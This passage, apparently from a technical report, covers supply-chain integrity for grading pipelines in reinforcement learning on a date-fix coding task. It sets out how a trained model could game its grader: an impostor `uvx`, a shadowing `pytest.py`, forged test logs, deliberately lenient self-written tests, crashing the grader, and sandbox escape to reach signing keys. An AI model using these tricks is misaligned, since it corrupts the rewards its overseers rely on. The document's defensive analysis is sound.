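*Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) distinguishes bitwise reproducibility from *functional reproducibility*, a looser standard that requires two images to contain the same components at the same versions. Functional reproducibility is reasonable for a scientist rerunning an old analysis, but it doesn't help much against tampering, because a doctored `pytest` can report any version number.

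A lab can do better than these averages because it writes its own build recipes. Solarin mostly recommends routine steps, such as pinning versions, deleting package caches, and keeping logs and machine identifiers out of the image. Through sustained effort, the Go programming language project has made its official compiler downloads reproducible. Since version 1.21, anyone can rebuild them on any platform and check that they match, and the project publishes the result of its own rebuild every day. Reward models are harder to reproduce, because a lab may be unable to rebuild one bit for bit even with the original data.

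Build recipes can also stop working over time. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) examined 18,904 versions of Android apps that had once been reproducible and found that 15,831 of them, or 83.7%, could still be built. In the other cases, tools or infrastructure had changed. A lab that expects to audit a training run years later should therefore store the grading images and the packages that went into them as well as the recipes.

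### A change that is absent from the source

Two rebuilders can produce the same wrong binary if they use the same compromised compiler. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed how a compiler can contain a change that appears nowhere in its source code.

His argument starts from the fact that the C compiler is written in C and compiles itself. Suppose a programmer wants it to recognize `\v` as the code for a vertical tab, which is character number 11. The existing compiler doesn't recognize `\v`, so the programmer writes the number 11 in the source and compiles. The new compiler does recognize `\v`, so the programmer can replace the 11 in the source with `\v` and compile again. From then on, the number is in the compiled program but not in the source, and each compiler passes it on to the next.

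Thompson used the same trick for an attack, with two additions to the compiler. One detected the source of the Unix login program and made the compiled version accept a password he knew. The other detected the source of the compiler and inserted both additions into the compiled version. Thompson compiled this compiler once, installed it and deleted the additions from the source. Anyone who then recompiled the clean source with the installed compiler got another compromised compiler.

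Cox (2023), in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, got the attack's original code from Thompson and ran it. The code consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. In the 1970s, Thompson had tricked another group at Bell Labs into installing the backdoored compiler. A bug made the compiler grow slightly each time it compiled itself. The group noticed this and eventually ended up with a clean copy.

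The date task's tests are in Python, but the standard Python interpreter is a compiled C program. A compromised C compiler could recognize the interpreter's source and produce an interpreter that counts the check on February as passed. A careful review of the test files, `pytest` and the interpreter's source would not find the problem. If every rebuilder used that compiler, their digests would still match.

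### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a paper first presented in 2005, develops a defense that Henry Spencer had suggested in 1998. It uses a second compiler to check the first. Write $A$ for the suspect compiler, $s$ for its supposed source, $T$ for the second compiler, and $c(s, X)$ for the program that results from compiling $s$ with $X$. In the simplest case, where $A$ is supposed to have compiled itself, the steps are:

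1. Compile $s$ with $A$ and check that the result is identical to $A$. This shows that the build is repeatable, though a compromised compiler can pass.
2. Compile $s$ with $T$. The result, $c(s, T)$, will have different bytes from $A$, because a different compiler produced it. But if $s$ is the true source of $A$, the two programs should behave in the same way.
3. Compile $s$ again, this time with $c(s, T)$.
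4. Compare the result with $A$, bit for bit. If the source is honest, then

$$c(s,\, c(s, T)) = c(s, A) = A$$

The method relies on $A$ and $c(s, T)$ being two translations of the same program, which should give the same output for the same input even if their compiled code differs. If $A$ contains a hidden change, that change cannot enter the second build, because $A$ never runs there, so the final comparison fails.

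This reasoning depends on four assumptions. First, $T$, the comparison program and the machines they run on must contain nothing that would affect this test in the way a hidden change in $A$ would. Second, $T$ must interpret the language features used in $s$ as $A$ does. Third, options and other settings that affect the output must be equivalent in both builds. Fourth, the compiler that $s$ describes must be deterministic, which is why reproducible builds are a precondition. $T$ can be slow, and even malicious in ways that don't affect the test.

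A match shows only that the program corresponds to its source, so someone still has to read the source. Wheeler also warns of a *pop-up attack*, in which an attacker adds the self-copying change to version 2 of the source and removes it from version 3. A reviewer who reads only versions 1 and 3 finds nothing, but the compiled version 3 is compromised. Running the test on every release avoids this.

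Wheeler first demonstrated the method on a small C compiler. His dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), adds a formal proof and extends the method to compilers built by a different "parent" compiler. It also reports tests on GCC, a large and widely used compiler, and on a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes a later application in which developers compiled GNU Mes, a small C compiler, on three Linux distributions and got identical results. Wheeler considers the added confidence limited because all three builds used versions of GCC and shared many other components.

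### Builders from the same model family

Wheeler developed this defense before language models could write compilers or run builds. A lab could now have models from one family write its build scripts, operate two separate rebuild services and maintain the program that compares the results. The services may have different machines and passwords, but the model family is common to every step, like the shared pipeline software in SLSA's objection.

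The models may make the same mistakes. Wheeler's dissertation discusses an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which different developers wrote programs to the same specification. When one program failed on an input, the others were more likely than chance to fail on it too. Two build scripts written by one model could easily share an error, such as skipping the digest check when a download comes from a mirror, and both services would then accept the same bad package.

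Wheeler argues that this result does not undermine diverse double-compiling. A self-copying attack takes clever, deliberate work, so it is very unlikely to arise by accident in both compilers, and the defender has good reason to believe that nobody planted it in the second one. The defender loses that reason when the two models come from the same family. If a model tends to weaken graders, a second copy has the same tendency, and the two copies could make the same edit without communicating. Their images would match only if the edits were identical to the bit, which is unlikely for a long insertion but quite possible for a one-line deletion.

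Wheeler lists four ways to make the second compiler more independent, and they carry over unevenly:

- *A different implementation.* The second compiler should be one that the model family neither wrote nor compiled. A model from another developer is a weaker substitute, since it may have learned from much of the same code.
- *An earlier date.* A compiler released before the model existed is unlikely to contain a change aimed at the lab's graders. The lab needs evidence that its copy is really the old one.
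- *A different environment.* Another processor and operating system help against changes hidden in system software. They do nothing about a model that operates both machines.
- *Altered source.* Renaming variables or reordering statements can defeat a trigger that looks for exact text, as Thompson's did. A language model can recognize a program under new variable names, so this probably helps least.

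The lab should also separate writing a build script from running it. If the model only writes the script, a person can read it, and a simple fixed program can run it on a machine the model can't access. A model that runs the build itself can change a file between steps, and the change won't appear in the script.

The most independent builder may therefore involve no model. According to Cox, anyone can reproduce the current Go compiler by starting with Go 1.4, which is written in C, and using each version to build the next. No version has to compile itself, so there is no cycle in which a change could survive outside the source. The sources of all the intermediate versions still need review, especially if a model contributed to them.

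Few labs should start with the compiler. Cox remarks that nobody needs Thompson's attack because far easier ones exist, and this is certainly true of the trainee in the date task.

### Two ways to install the test runner

Harbor's sample script installs `pytest` at grading time, after the trainee has finished. The alternative is to put `pytest` in the image beforehand. A hermetic recipe for that might look like this, with an invented digest:

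```
FROM python@sha256:c04d...
COPY wheels/ /wheels/
COPY requirements.txt /wheels/
RUN pip install --no-index --find-links=/wheels \
    --require-hashes -r /wheels/requirements.txt
```

The `wheels` folder contains the package files for `pytest` and everything it depends on, and `requirements.txt` lists their versions and digests. The installer rejects any file with the wrong digest and does not use the package index. The lab also turns off the network for the whole build.

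| Alteration | `pytest` installed at grading time | `pytest` packaged and pinned |
|---|---|---|
| Someone hijacks the `pytest` account and publishes a doctored release | It grades the next episode | No effect, unless the author pins the doctored release |
| The trainee leaves a configuration file that names a different package index | The script may install the trainee's version | No effect, because the script installs nothing |
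| The trainee edits the installed copy of `pytest` | There may be no copy to edit yet | It works if grading takes place in the same container |
| The trainee puts an impostor command where the shell will find it first | It works if grading takes place in the same container | The same |
| An intruder on the build machine doctors the image | It works | It works, unless an independent rebuilder compares digests |

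Pinning is worthwhile even without an attacker. Suppose eight episodes all fix the bug in the same way, but after the fourth is graded, the package index starts serving a new `pytest` release that is incompatible with the test file. The first four episodes score 1 and the last four score 0, which gives them group-relative advantages of +1 and −1, so the trainer rewards and penalizes identical behavior. Installing packages at grading time also requires a network connection, which code in the trainee's patch could use.

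The packaged version has its own weakness, because the trainee can access `pytest` earlier. Malka and colleagues explain in their Docker study that an image is a fixed snapshot made of read-only layers, while a container is a running environment with its own file system. When a container starts, Docker adds a writable layer on top of the image. If the trainee has permission to edit `pytest`, its edits go into that layer, and the image's digest stays the same. Because the build finishes before the trainee runs its first command, independent rebuilders could confirm every byte of the image while the container's edited copy of `pytest` reported success for every test.

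Grading in a fresh container excludes those edits. But the trainee's patch has to go into that container, and it can contain more than a fix. Suppose `test.sh` changes to the library's main folder and runs `python -m pytest`. Python looks for modules in the current folder first, so if the patch includes a file named `pytest.py`, Python runs that file instead of the pinned package. Python's `-I` option removes the current folder from the search, but the task author has to know to use it.

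## How the trained model differs from the attackers in supply chain threat models

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) describes the recurring threat model in supply chain security as malicious code that enters through compromised dependencies, build systems or distribution channels. These attackers tamper with software before it reaches the user. The model being trained instead works on the machine that receives the software, so it can add a `pytest.py` to its patch without access to the package index, the build service or the registry.

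Research on attacks against AI systems often treats the trained model as the victim. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) studies three ways an attacker can plant a backdoor (a hidden behavior activated by a trigger) in an AI agent: poisoning the training data, supplying a corrupted base model, or poisoning the environment from which the developer collects training examples. In all three cases, the agent itself does not attack anyone until training is over.

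### Where the trainee could act

SLSA labels the points of attack in a software supply chain from A to I, starting with the people who write the software and ending with those who use it. The table gives each threat's equivalent in the date task. The last column is a judgment about an ordinary sandbox where the model being trained can run any command.

| Threat | Typical case | In the date task | Could the trainee do it? |
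|---|---|---|---|
| A. Producer | SpySheriff, a supposed anti-spyware program, was malicious | The author of `test.py` makes it too lenient on purpose | Only if the trainee or a related model writes graders |
| B. Authoring and reviewing | A contractor pushed a commit that redirected cryptocurrency | Someone proposes deleting the February check | Yes, if the lab also uses the trainee as a coding agent on its own repositories |
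| C. Source control | An attacker compromised the PHP project's Git server | Someone breaks into the server that stores the tests | Unlikely without a network path and either a vulnerability or an administrator's password |
| D. Build parameters | An attacker published software that did not come from its stated source | Someone builds the image from a branch without the February check | Only with a credential for requesting builds |
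| E. Build process | SolarWinds | Someone puts a doctored test runner in the build cache | Yes, if the platform also compiles the trainee's code and isolates builds poorly |
| F. Publication | An attacker used leaked credentials to upload a doctored Codecov file | Someone uploads a doctored image | Only with a registry credential, which a careless configuration might leave in the sandbox |
| G. Distribution | A mirror of a package registry serves malicious packages | A shared package cache serves a doctored `pytest` | Yes, if sandboxes can write to the cache |
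| H. Selection | An attacker uploads a package whose name resembles a popular one | A leftover configuration file sends the installer to another package index | Easily, if `test.sh` installs packages in the same container |
| I. Usage | An attacker logs in with default credentials | A genuine `test.sh` runs in a container that holds the impostor `uvx` | Easily, if grading takes place in the trainee's container |

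SLSA describes publication as the most direct threat because it is the easiest to carry out, but selection and usage are easier for the trainee. The impostor `uvx` fits best under usage, since the grader is unmodified and the lab has run it in an unsafe place. SLSA does not address improper usage but suggests that efforts such as Secure by Design may.

Two other parts of the specification suit ordinary software but fit training badly. SLSA gives unit tests as an example use of Build Level 0, which has no requirements. A developer's unit tests usually inform a decision about some other product, whereas in the date task the test results change the trainee's weights. SLSA also excludes runtime dependencies (packages that a program loads when it runs) unless the build loads them too. The date library, part of which the trainee wrote, is a runtime dependency of `test.py`.

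### Position, memory and fear of consequences

Supply chain threat models do consider attackers on the inside. SLSA defines a *tenant*, someone who runs builds on a shared platform, as an untrusted user, and a tenant can execute arbitrary commands much as the trainee can. But the isolation rules protect one tenant's build from another's, while the trainee targets the verdict on its own work. Build Level 3 covers only running a "well-intentioned build" securely, and a container that the trainee has filled with impostor programs does not qualify.

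Attackers also differ in what they can lose. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) compares four kinds of attacker who might corrupt an advanced AI system. Nation states risk diplomatic consequences and sanctions, insiders risk criminal prosecution, and terrorists risk both prosecution and military retaliation. A misaligned AI system risks being retrained, modified or decommissioned. Those risks could deter a model that anticipates them and has goals it wants to protect, but not a trainee that leaves a wrapper script behind by accident.

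Controls that work by deterrence are less useful against the trained model. SLSA Build Level 2 requires the platform to have some control to stop tenants from altering provenance, but sets no minimum strength for it. The purpose is to deter people who face legal or financial risk, such as employees who could lose their jobs. Such a control protects against the trained model only to the extent that it is technically difficult to bypass, and it may be easy to bypass.

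A lab can penalize tampering through the reward, but only when it detects the tampering. Suppose that seven of eight episodes fail honestly and a checker detects a forgery in the eighth. If the lab also scores the forgery as 0, the group has no effect on the weights. If the lab scores it as −1, the group-relative formula gives the forgery an advantage of −2.65 and each honest failure +0.38, so the update discourages that forgery. A forgery that the checker misses still gets +2.65. Over many updates, training therefore shifts the model from forgeries that the checker can detect toward ones it can't.

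The trained model's weights carry what it has learned into later episodes, even if a lab applies Build Level 3's rule of a new environment for each build to its sandboxes and deletes everything in them after each episode. Every sandbox uses the same weights, so once an update makes the `uvx` trick more likely, it is more likely in all the episodes that use the new weights, including episodes on unrelated tasks.

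In some ways the trainee is weaker than a human intruder. It has about 15 minutes per episode and nowhere private to keep notes. The lab can record every command the trainee runs, stop it at any point, replay an episode, and restore the weights from before a suspicious update. Investigators of the SolarWinds attack had no such power over the intruders.

### A million episodes

Suppose the model being trained has a one-in-a-million chance per episode of finding a way to alter the grader. A human intruder with the same odds per attempt would have about a one-in-100,000 chance of succeeding in ten attempts. A training run with 2,000 steps, 64 tasks per step and eight attempts per task has 1,024,000 episodes. At the mean length of 920 seconds that Du and colleagues measured, a million episodes would take about 29 years if run one after another, or 11 days in 1,000 parallel containers.

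If the episodes are independent and each has a chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $n$ episodes is

$$1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np}$$

With $p = 10^{-6}$ and $n = 10^6$, the chance of at least one occurrence is $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%. After three million episodes, it rises to 95%. To keep it below 1% over a million episodes, the lab would need to reduce the chance per episode to about one in 100 million.

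Treating episodes as independent is optimistic, mainly because the trainer reinforces the first successful forgery. If episodes were independent, a million of them would produce one success on average, which would probably do little harm. But suppose, as an invented example, that each reinforced forgery makes the next one ten times as likely. The second success then takes 100,000 more episodes on average, the third takes another 10,000, and so on down to ten for the sixth. These five successes take about 111,000 episodes on average, while independent episodes would need five million.

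If an update raises the probability of each of 13 uncertain tokens in a sequence by 20%, the whole sequence becomes $1.2^{13}$, or about 10.7, times as likely, so a tenfold increase is possible. But updates for other tasks may lower the probabilities of the same tokens, and the model being trained may never produce the same sequence again.

The chance of a first successful forgery may also rise during training, before any forgery has earned a reward. Honest work on the date library rewards skill with shell scripts and search paths, and a trainee needs the same skills to get the impostor `uvx` to work.

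Shared flaws can make the 63% figure too high. Suppose the framework has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a particular hole, and the trainee would find that hole in 1 of every 1,000 episodes. The average chance per episode is still one in a million, but the chance of at least one success over the whole run is only about 0.1%, because the hole probably doesn't exist. If it does exist, the lab should expect about 1,000 successes even without reinforcement. The simple formula shows why a tiny chance per episode isn't reassuring, but it shouldn't be read as a forecast.

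### What Level 3 is worth as the trainee improves

At Build Level 3, forging provenance requires a vulnerability "beyond the capabilities of most adversaries". This standard is relative to a population of attackers and doesn't set a fixed level of skill. The trainee becomes more skilled during the run because the lab is training it to be better at software. Everitt and colleagues expected reward tampering to become more common as agents grew more capable.

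Suppose that early in training, the trainee has a one-in-a-billion chance per episode of escaping from its build environment and reaching the signing key. The risk that this happens at least once in a million episodes is 0.1%. If the chance per episode later rises to one in a million, the risk over the next million episodes is 63%, even though the platform and its Level 3 label have not changed.

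Under SLSA, platform operators should renew their certification regularly, and the platform in its example of a small software team undergoes a penetration test once a year. A trainee could improve a great deal between annual tests. A lab that relies on the isolation should repeat the test during the training run, using a model at least as capable as the current trainee.

If the signing key is on the same machine as the trainee's code and only a container separates them, the trainee can reach the key by finding a flaw in the container software. If the lab builds graders on machines that never run the trainee's code, a trainee that escapes its sandbox still needs a network path and a flaw in the build platform to reach the key. A lab can arrange this separation more easily than a public build service can, because a public service has to run code from strangers.

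### Changing the reward function or its inputs

Everitt and colleagues model their two types of tampering separately, and a slightly simplified formula can combine them:

$$r = R\big(O(S;\theta_O);\,\theta_R\big)$$

$S$ is the state of the world, including the code in the date module. $O$ is the process that turns this state into information for the grader, and $R$ is the reward function that turns that information into a score. The parameters $\theta_O$ and $\theta_R$ describe how $O$ and $R$ currently work.

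The trainee is supposed to raise $r$ by improving $S$. If it plants the impostor `uvx`, it changes $\theta_R$, because `test.sh` runs the program of that name to produce the result. If it types "17 passed" into a log that a judge reads, it changes $\theta_O$, because the log no longer reflects what the tests did. Hard-coding the answer for 31 January is gaming, and it changes only $S$.

Reward function tampering includes *wireheading*, which changes the reward program or its output, and *feedback tampering*, which interferes with how people train or update the program. Everitt and colleagues illustrate both with a grid on which an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. The initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. A user corrects it if the agent walks past the user, and special tiles flip the value of a rock or a diamond between −1 and +1. An agent that maximizes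 its observed reward sets both values to +1 and collects everything. Feedback tampering is similarly possible when a lab keeps updating a reward model from people's judgments of the trainee's outputs.

The formula doesn't specify what counts as part of the grader. Everitt and colleagues say that what counts as tampering depends on which part of the environment the designers regard as the reward function and on the conditions they assume will hold. Task authors should therefore document both. If the documentation for the date task mentions only `test.py`, it is unclear whether replacing `uvx` breaks a rule.

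Everitt and colleagues also show how to check where an incentive to tamper could exist, using a diagram with an arrow wherever one thing can influence another. If no path leads from the agent's actions through the reward program to the reward, the agent can gain nothing by altering that program. Running a pinned grader on a separate machine removes this path if the separation holds. The path through the grader's inputs has to remain, because a patch that couldn't affect the score would be useless for training.

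When an agent and its reward function share observations, corrupting the grader's inputs can also harm the agent, which discourages tampering to some extent. For example, a car that falsifies its own GPS position can no longer navigate by it. In the date task, however, the trainee has no further use for the log that the judge reads, so it loses nothing by falsifying it.

Most of the paper's remedies change what the agent maximizes. In one, the agent evaluates future outcomes with its current reward function, so it gains nothing by installing one that gives higher rewards. Pinning the grader is a control outside the agent that has a partly similar effect, because the trainer always uses the original $\theta_R$. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that preventing tampering does not solve the problem of specifying a good reward function.

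### Two older models of integrity

Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), written at MITRE for the US Air Force, says a subsystem has integrity if others can trust it to follow a well-defined code of behavior. The definition doesn't require the code of behavior to be a good one, so a grader that faithfully checks only 31 January would have integrity in this sense.

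Biba assigned integrity levels to programs and data and compared three main policies:

- Under the *strict integrity* policy, a program may not modify anything above its own level or read anything below it.
- Under the *low-water mark* policy, a program may read anything, but its level drops to that of the lowest data it has read.
- Under the *ring* policy, a program may read anything and keeps its level. It still may not modify anything above that level.

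Suppose the grader and the score record are at level 2, while the trainee and its patch are at level 1. All three policies prevent the trainee from editing `test.py`. But the grader has to read the patch, which strict integrity forbids. The low-water mark policy permits the read, but the grader then drops to level 1 and can no longer write to the score record. Only the ring policy lets the grader both read the patch and record a score, and it leaves the grader responsible for validating what it reads.

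MITRE counts executing a file as a form of reading it. By this standard, when `test.py` imports the trainee's date module, a level-2 program reads level-1 data without validating it. If the grader instead runs the module in a separate process and accepts only a date from it, the grader can validate that date.

MITRE also describes a variant that makes improper changes apparent instead of preventing them, an early form of tamper evidence. Whenever a low-level program modifies data, the data's level drops too. MITRE considers this ill-suited to computer systems, because careless use would reduce everything to the lowest level. It would also work badly for rewards, because every score depends on a patch from the trainee, so honest and forged scores would both end up at level 1.

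A policy that David Clark and David Wilson proposed in 1987 fits grading better. They argued that earlier work had favored secrecy, which the defense establishment needed, over integrity, which businesses needed. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* lists separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail as the basis of their policy. In a *well-formed transaction*, users change data only through an approved procedure that keeps the data consistent, as when a bank's program debits one account and credits another by the same amount.

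Clark and Wilson's model also lets an approved procedure take untrusted input and either convert it into trusted data or reject it. Grading a patch can work the same way. In the date task, only the grading program could write a score, and whoever approves that program could not also earn rewards from it. The audit trail would need to identify the patch, the grader and the test output behind each score, so that somebody could later work out why a patch scored 1.

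### Integrity, confidentiality and validity

All three of Biba's policies let the trainee read `test.py`, because reading a file doesn't change it. If the trainee finds the expected answers there and copies them into the date module, it breaches the grader's confidentiality without affecting its integrity. A score can also be misleading without any improper reads or changes, because the tests may measure the wrong thing.

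| Property | What it means for the date task | A failure | A suitable defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Nobody has improperly changed the grader, its inputs or the score | The impostor `uvx` reports success | Digests, signatures and a separate grading container |
| Confidentiality | The trainee has not seen the hidden tests or the reference fix | The trainee finds the fix in the repository's history | Remove the later history and supply the tests only after the trainee stops |
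| Validity | A score of 1 means that the bug is fixed | The tests check only 31 January | Review the tests, vary the dates and have people inspect some high-scoring patches |

Banerjee and Aarne use the standard security triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Signing addresses only integrity, so the signature on `test.py` still verifies after the trainee has read the file. The triad does not include validity, perhaps because security engineers usually take a system's purpose as given.

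The grader's availability can affect training too. If a framework discards every episode in which the grader crashes, a trainee that crashes the grader after a failed attempt avoids a negative advantage. A lab should investigate these episodes before discarding them.

Hidden tests are difficult to keep secret over a long training run. A pass-or-fail score reveals at most one bit about them, but the model may attempt the same task many times, and each update can store some of that information in the weights. The model may eventually learn the tests' quirks without opening the test file. The lab can replace the tests from time to time, but each new version needs its own review, build and digest.

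Integrity is easier to check for most graders than for the model being trained. Banerjee and Aarne explain that weights change so often during training that there is no stable digest to compare them with. Test files and containers can stay fixed for the whole run, and so can a reward model unless the lab retrains it during the run.

### Graders written by the trainee or its relatives

Writing tests for thousands of tasks takes a lot of work, so a lab may ask a model to do it. If that model is the trainee, an earlier copy of it, or another model trained from the same base, a possible tamperer is writing the grader and doesn't need to break into anything. It can write a test that checks a date's month but not its day, and the lab's own build service will package and sign that test.

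SLSA explicitly excludes code quality and producers who intentionally make malicious software from its scope, and both exclusions apply here. It can reduce the risk from insiders in organizations the user already trusts. But it suggests no technical remedy for a malicious producer, and says that users need another basis for trust, such as an active user community or the producer's legal and reputational incentives. A model has no comparable incentives.

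SLSA defines *source* as an artifact that people directly wrote or reviewed, and does not trace provenance further back. If a person reviews a `test.py` that a model wrote, the file counts as source, and the definition does not require a record of which model wrote it. If nobody reviews the file, it would be more accurate to treat it as the output of a build whose inputs include a prompt and a set of weights.

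Labs should record the model in both cases. If they later find that one model wrote lenient tests, they can look up the other graders it wrote. Banerjee and Aarne recommend a similar record for synthetic training data. Independent rebuilding is less promising, because a model may write a different file each time. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* lists non-determinism among the reasons conventional defenses fall short against attacks on data and models.

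Two-person review helps, provided that both reviewers are people. SLSA's list of threats recommends requiring two people to review even a robot's changes, although Source Level 4 allows an exception for trusted robots. SLSA also warns against letting one actor control several accounts with review rights. Two coding agents running the same weights should count as one actor, even if they have different names and passwords. Otherwise one account could write a lenient test and the other could approve it.

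According to SLSA, its controls do not address two trusted people who collude, a harmless-looking change that tricks a reviewer, or a reviewer who approves without reading. Reviewers seem likely to approve without reading at the scale of a training run. If two people each spend ten minutes on each of 10,000 test files, they need a combined 3,333 hours, or about 83 forty-hour weeks. Even a careful reviewer may be unable to tell a deliberately weak test from an honest oversight.

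The lab can make review easier by running each new grader on patches with known faults. For the date task, one patch might return 1 March and another might fix January but break every other month. If either patch scores 1, the test is too lenient, whether or not its author intended that. People or an unrelated model should write these patches, since related models may miss the same faults.

### Least privilege and separation of duties

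Older security principles still cover much of this. Under *least privilege*, which MITRE was already applying in 1977, each program gets only the access its task requires. The trainee needs a shell and write access to the date library, but it doesn't need a registry credential, a way to request builds, write access to a shared package cache, an open network connection, or access to the container where grading takes place. Removing these blocks the easiest versions of threats D, F, G, H and I, whether or not the trainee intends any harm.

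Expert opinion supports both the existing tools and the need for a new threat model. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society. Permission frameworks for AI agents ranked third for importance, and threat modeling of AI systems that attack their own hosting infrastructure ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness. These rankings don't show how well either measure works, and the paper discloses that several coauthors have ties to companies that sell related services.

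The principles need adjusting for a model in training. An administrator normally gives an employee more access as trust grows. A lab should instead choose permissions that would be safe for the most capable model it expects by the end of the run, since an open network connection that is harmless in the first week may be dangerous by the last.

Separation of duties has to apply to weights as well as accounts. In the date task, the lab could let the trainee attempt the fix, have a person approve the tests, and keep the signing key with a team that does neither. If copies of the trainee do all three jobs under different user names, an access-control audit may find nothing wrong, but a single update to the weights can change how they do all three.

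## Prototypes that attest reward models and evaluation data

Suppose the lab also wants the trainee's patches to be easy to read. It collects pairs of patches, asks people which patch in each pair is more readable, and trains a reward model to predict their choices. A patch that passes the tests in the date task now also earns a readability score between 0 and 1. The grading pipeline therefore includes the reward model's weights, which are several billion learned numbers, and anyone who alters them changes what the trainee learns.

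### Why weights are harder to check than tests

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* distinguishes *symbolic* artifacts, such as scripts and container images, from *trained* artifacts, whose behavior people can't infer by inspecting them. A reviewer who reads `test.py` can notice that the check on February is missing, but nobody can review weights this way.

Rebuilding doesn't help much either, because training rarely produces the same weights twice. Computers round the result of each floating-point addition, so the order of the additions matters. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, $(10^{16} + 1) - 10^{16}$ gives 0, but $(10^{16} - 10^{16}) + 1$ gives 1. A GPU performs many additions in parallel, in an order that can vary, and the rounding differences compound over millions of updates.

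An intruder on the lab's training cluster could exploit this by training the reward model to prefer patches that contain a certain phrase. The lab couldn't detect the tampering by retraining the model on clean machines and comparing digests, because the digests would differ even without an intruder. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* argues that SLSA and in-toto only move this problem, because the lab then has to trust whoever issues the attestation.

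Scores can vary even when the weights stay the same. GPU drivers and inference engines (the programs that run a trained model) differ in how they round, so the same patch might score 0.7310 on one server and 0.7311 on another. GRPO can turn this difference into a strong training signal because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If seven patches score 0.7310 and the eighth scores 0.7311, the eighth gets an advantage of about +2.65, the same as a forged 1 among seven zeros. The constant that prevents division by zero will reduce this advantage if it is large enough. Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, gives the eighth patch an advantage of less than +0.0001.

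The lab can reduce the problem by checking the pipeline in pieces. It can verify the steps that repeat exactly, such as preparing the data and converting files, by comparing digests. It then needs another kind of evidence only for the training.

### What a signature on the weights establishes

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes three kinds of signed claim about a model. An *integrity claim* gives the model's digest, a *provenance claim* gives the process and inputs that produced it, and a *property claim* gives some other fact, such as a test score. Each claim comes from an identified signer, and the user decides which signers to trust.

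If the grading server verifies an integrity claim from the reward model team, it has the file the team signed. As with signed test code, the contents may still be wrong. For example, the reward model might give high marks to any patch with long comments. CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not inherently guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. A property claim, such as 85% agreement with human raters, would be more informative, but only if the lab trusts whoever ran the test.

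The guide mainly addresses attacks by compromised distributors and malicious insiders. An insider could alter the weights between training and publication, so CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication. Users should verify the signature after downloading the model and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory. They still have to trust the signer, the system that links signers to keys, and the program that checks signatures.

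A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, a configuration file and a *tokenizer*, which splits text into the units that the model processes. The signer lists their digests in a *manifest* and signs the list, so nobody can combine one version's weights with another version's tokenizer. For very large files, the manifest can list digests of separate portions, which a computer can calculate in parallel. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes the OpenSSF Model Signing specification for such signatures and a library that implements it.

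*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing GPT2-XL, an 8.6-gigabyte language model with 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function. At the slowest rate, a 140-gigabyte reward model would take about seven minutes. A lab could easily accept this delay once per training run, but might be tempted to skip hashing if hundreds of grading servers restart often.

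### Checking weights on the GPU

Gan and Ghodsi built Sentry to remove that temptation. An ordinary hash function processes a file's blocks one after another. Sentry uses a Merkle tree instead, so thousands of GPU threads can each hash a separate 8,192-byte block in parallel. The model's provider computes the root digest on a GPU and signs it. The user loads the weights into GPU memory, recomputes the digest there, and verifies the signature.

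With the SHA-3 hash function, Sentry hashed GPT2-XL on a GPU up to 269 times as fast as a CPU did. With SHA-256, it was at most about 30 times as fast on the same GPU, because modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256. The version that used the least extra memory needed 54 megabytes for the 8.6-gigabyte model.

Sentry's threat model covers an attacker who alters the model in transit, at the site that hosts it, or on the user's disk. If an employee swaps the reward model's file after an earlier check but before the server loads it, Sentry will detect the swap. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the signing and verifying machines are secure, and they do not cover changes to weights already in GPU memory.

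Sentry can also authenticate datasets, including the human comparisons that the lab uses to train its reward model. Training programs usually shuffle their data, which would change an ordinary digest. Sentry therefore hashes each example separately and adds the hashes so that the total is the same in any order. In tests with small batches, this took 13% of the data-loading time for an image dataset and 5% for a text dataset, compared with 41% and 76% on an ordinary processor.

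However, Sentry checks the signature only after the last batch, when the total is complete. By then, a doctored comparison in the first batch will already have changed the reward model. The lab would need to keep the new weights out of use until the check passes, or hash the whole dataset before training starts.

### Recording the training job

Hashes and signatures on finished weights don't show how the lab produced them. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a platform that runs training jobs and issues a signed *bill of materials* for each, listing everything that went into the model. The model's creator, who is treated as untrusted, uploads a dataset, a base model and some settings. A worker program downloads them, trains the model in a container, hashes the inputs and outputs, signs an in-toto record and the bill of materials, and stores the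 results.

Producing the bill of materials took about 0.4 seconds per job, regardless of length. That is 3% of a 13-second job and less than 0.2% of a job lasting nearly four minutes. The platform detected unauthorized changes to every kind of file it recorded.

These guarantees depend on preventing users from running their own code on the platform, because code running beside the recorder could falsify the record. The prototype accepts only approved workflows for classification and regression on images and tables, so the lab could not train its readability model there without adding a new workflow. It could not train a coding agent there at all, because a coding agent has to run commands. Vandendriessche and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker who escapes from the container could compromise the process, and that a valid but poisoned dataset would pass.

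AIBoMGen relies on the honesty of the platform's operator. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) tries to avoid that assumption by using a *trusted execution environment*, a hardware feature that isolates a program's memory even from the machine's administrator. The hardware can also sign a statement about which software is running inside, which is called remote attestation in trusted computing. Atlas combines this with software supply chain attestation.

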